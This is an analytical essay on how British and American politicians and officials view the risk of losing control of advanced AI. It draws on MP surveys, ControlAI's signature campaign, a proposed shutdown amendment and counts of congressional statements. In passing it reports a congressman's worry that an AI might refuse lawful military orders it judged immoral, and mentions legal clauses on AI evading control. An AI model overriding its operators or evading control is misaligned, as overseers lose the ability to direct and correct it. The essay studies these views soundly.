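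The consultants read too much into these answers by treating them as a measure of what worries politicians. An MP who thinks the argument is nonsense could still choose it because she has seen it persuade her colleagues. But some people will attribute a fear to their colleagues more readily than admit to it themselves. The argument is also broad enough that an MP who is thinking of deepfakes could choose it.

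The same MPs chose which of six replies to critics of AI would be most persuasive to their colleagues. A third chose the argument that AI will probably augment more jobs than it replaces, and a quarter chose the promise of a human "in the loop". Fewer chose the safeguards that ministers cite most often. Britain's leadership of global cooperation, for which the pollsters gave the Bletchley Declaration as an example, got 12%, and AISI's testing got 10%.

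Until recently, few studies had examined what American policymakers thought about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, identifies only one earlier study. In it, Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery.

### Politicians who signed a warning

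Politicians also reveal something about their views when they put their own names to a statement. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 had signed its statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, almost equally divided between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. (lgonza belongs to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and declares this as a conflict of interest.)

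The signatories first note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. This lets them raise the risk without asserting it themselves. They then say in their own voice that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. The claim about security is firmer than almost anything ministers have said, but it doesn't mention loss of control, and a signatory could instead fear a superintelligence that obeys a hostile state.

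The signatories aren't a random sample of parliamentarians, for several reasons:

- ControlAI's staff decided whom to approach, and politicians decided whether to meet them.
- Most signatories had just heard one side of the argument from the people who wanted their signature.
- ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who are freer than ministers to depart from the government's line.
- A politician who heard the argument and rejected it had no opposing statement to sign.

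About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign. The others may have doubted the danger, or accepted it but disliked the proposed regulation. The roughly 46 MPs who signed are about 7% of the House of Commons, so at least that share is willing to endorse such a warning in public, but we can infer little from this about the other MPs. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers", as quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. If he is right, many MPs have no private view on the subject.

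The signatures aren't 125 independent judgements either. Lord Fairfax, who had asked the government about McCallum's warning, called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" in the Lords debate that January and thanked ControlAI for its help with the speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A Labour supporter of the campaign, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, and a London politician quoted by Fortune (2026) both argued, as the campaign statement does, that AI companies themselves acknowledge the danger. Politicians can sincerely believe something they learned at a briefing, but those who repeat it may all be relying on one source.

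The LabourList article also criticised the author's own side, which makes it more informative than a signature alone. Its author wanted a law against pursuing superintelligence and blamed "competing priorities" for the government's failure to introduce a bill. That explanation suggests ministers neglected the subject rather than examined and dismissed it.

Former ministers are more informative signatories than most because they have seen how government handles such risks. Those who signed include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Viscount Camrose. Camrose was minister for AI under Sunak when Britain published its risk papers, so he knew the official case for worry and the official doubts about it. But he is a Conservative, and the statement reminds a Labour government of a promise it hasn't kept, so he may also have had a partisan reason to sign.

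Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report on what might cause one, including superintelligent AI. ControlAI helped draft it. The amendment is better evidence of worry about losing control than a signature, but the shutdown power would also be useful against hackers, as would the shut-off mechanisms in China's framework. Backbenchers can also propose such a power without being responsible for the consequences of using it.

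Darren Jones, who had recently been a Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence in September 2026. He said he didn't want a ban on innovation, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He wanted governments to act whether or not the danger was exaggerated, so his letter doesn't show how likely he thought it was. He also didn't say what his former colleagues believed.

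### What insiders have reported

The most direct claim about what British officials privately thought is second-hand. In May 2023 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, told The Times that Foreign Office officials had consulted many people and "concluded that loss of control was a plausible and extremely high-significance outcome" (quoted in The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’*). Russell complained that the government had then published its approach to regulation as if AI companies were making cars.

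Russell had some access to the government, which had asked him to work with it earlier that year. But he also wanted ministers to act, and had signed an open letter about an "out-of-control race" between AI companies, so he had reason to stress whatever supported his case. "Plausible" is also vague, and the Government Office for Science later applied it to all five of its scenarios for 2030.

If Russell's account is accurate, officials in at least one department had seriously considered the danger and reached a view on it months before the Bletchley summit. The Foreign Office and the ministers responsible for regulation would also have been drawing different conclusions at the same time, so the published policy would have been a poor guide to what the Foreign Office thought.

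American insiders have mostly described their own views, not those of their colleagues. Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, told a congressional committee in June 2025 that America was in two races, a commercial one with China and another towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time and our own creation" (Beall, 2025). Beall was very alarmed, but his testimony shows only what one former official believed after leaving the Pentagon.

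*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 where members of Congress spoke more informally. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses. John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. This was a fairly literal worry about losing control of AI, but McGuire imagined a system that was too scrupulous, while most warnings are about systems that do harm. All three members might have given the same answer to a survey question about whether AI "worries" them.

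After the summer's break-ins, legislators talked more directly about loss of control. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) reported that members of both parties were floating proposals amid growing concern about developers losing control of their models.

### Counting what politicians and governments say

A count can cover far more people than interviews can. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, the author had one language model search the web for every member of Congress's public statements on AI. A second model then scored the statements on three scales:

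- how seriously the member takes artificial general intelligence
- how worried the member is about a risk to humanity as a whole
- how far competition with China drives the member's position

By this method, about 20 of the 535 members take artificial general intelligence seriously. The author listed 21 and described seven of them as mainly or only concerned with the race against China. A politician can therefore expect extremely powerful AI without publicly worrying about losing control of it. The search found no substantial statements from another 151 members.

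The author checked many of the quotations and some of the scores, and warned that the scores are noisy. A reader who works in policy said the more basic problem is that members' public statements may differ from their beliefs, so researchers should also compare the statements with votes. The 151 silent members are especially hard to interpret, because a congresswoman who privately puts the risk at 5% has little reason to mention it if no voter asks.

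Researchers can also miscount the risks in laws and declarations if they rely on keyword searches. A search for "loss of control" would miss the Bletchley Declaration and the public text of Biden's 2024 memorandum, though both deal with related dangers. A search of Chinese texts for *shikong* would wrongly include a passage about misuse. Researchers can avoid these errors by reading and categorizing each passage, but they need a written rule for borderline phrases such as "issues of control" and a second reader to check that others would apply the rule the same way.

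Even with accurate coding, the clause on evading control in California, New York and Illinois would count as three mentions, although two of the states largely copied the first. Counts measure attention better than belief. They can show that a subject disappeared from summit texts after Seoul, but a government that mentions fraud ten times and loss of control once may simply encounter fraud more often.

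### How private views compare with the published wording

The private views on record vary more than the published wording. People who have worked in government disagree widely about the odds, as Bengio and colleagues found experts do, and a single negotiated sentence can't express both a 15% estimate and a 75% one. It isn't clear whether the private views are stronger or weaker overall than the published wording.

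The median answer can also be reconciled with official caution, because under Britain's Probability Yardstick an analyst would have to call a 33% chance "unlikely". An official with that private estimate could honestly approve a statement that many readers would find reassuring.

Whether people are more or less worried in private than public statements suggest probably depends on the group. American specialists in the IST survey seem more worried than the White House's public statements suggest, while many British MPs may have thought less about the subject than the warning Burnham read to them in November implies. Both comparisons are tentative. Respondents gave a probability in only one of these surveys, and they were all in the United States and mostly already interested in AI. None of the surveys covered Chinese or EU officials.

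The IST survey offers one explanation for how governments could believe in the risk and still not act. Of the respondents who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. But respondents also said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control.
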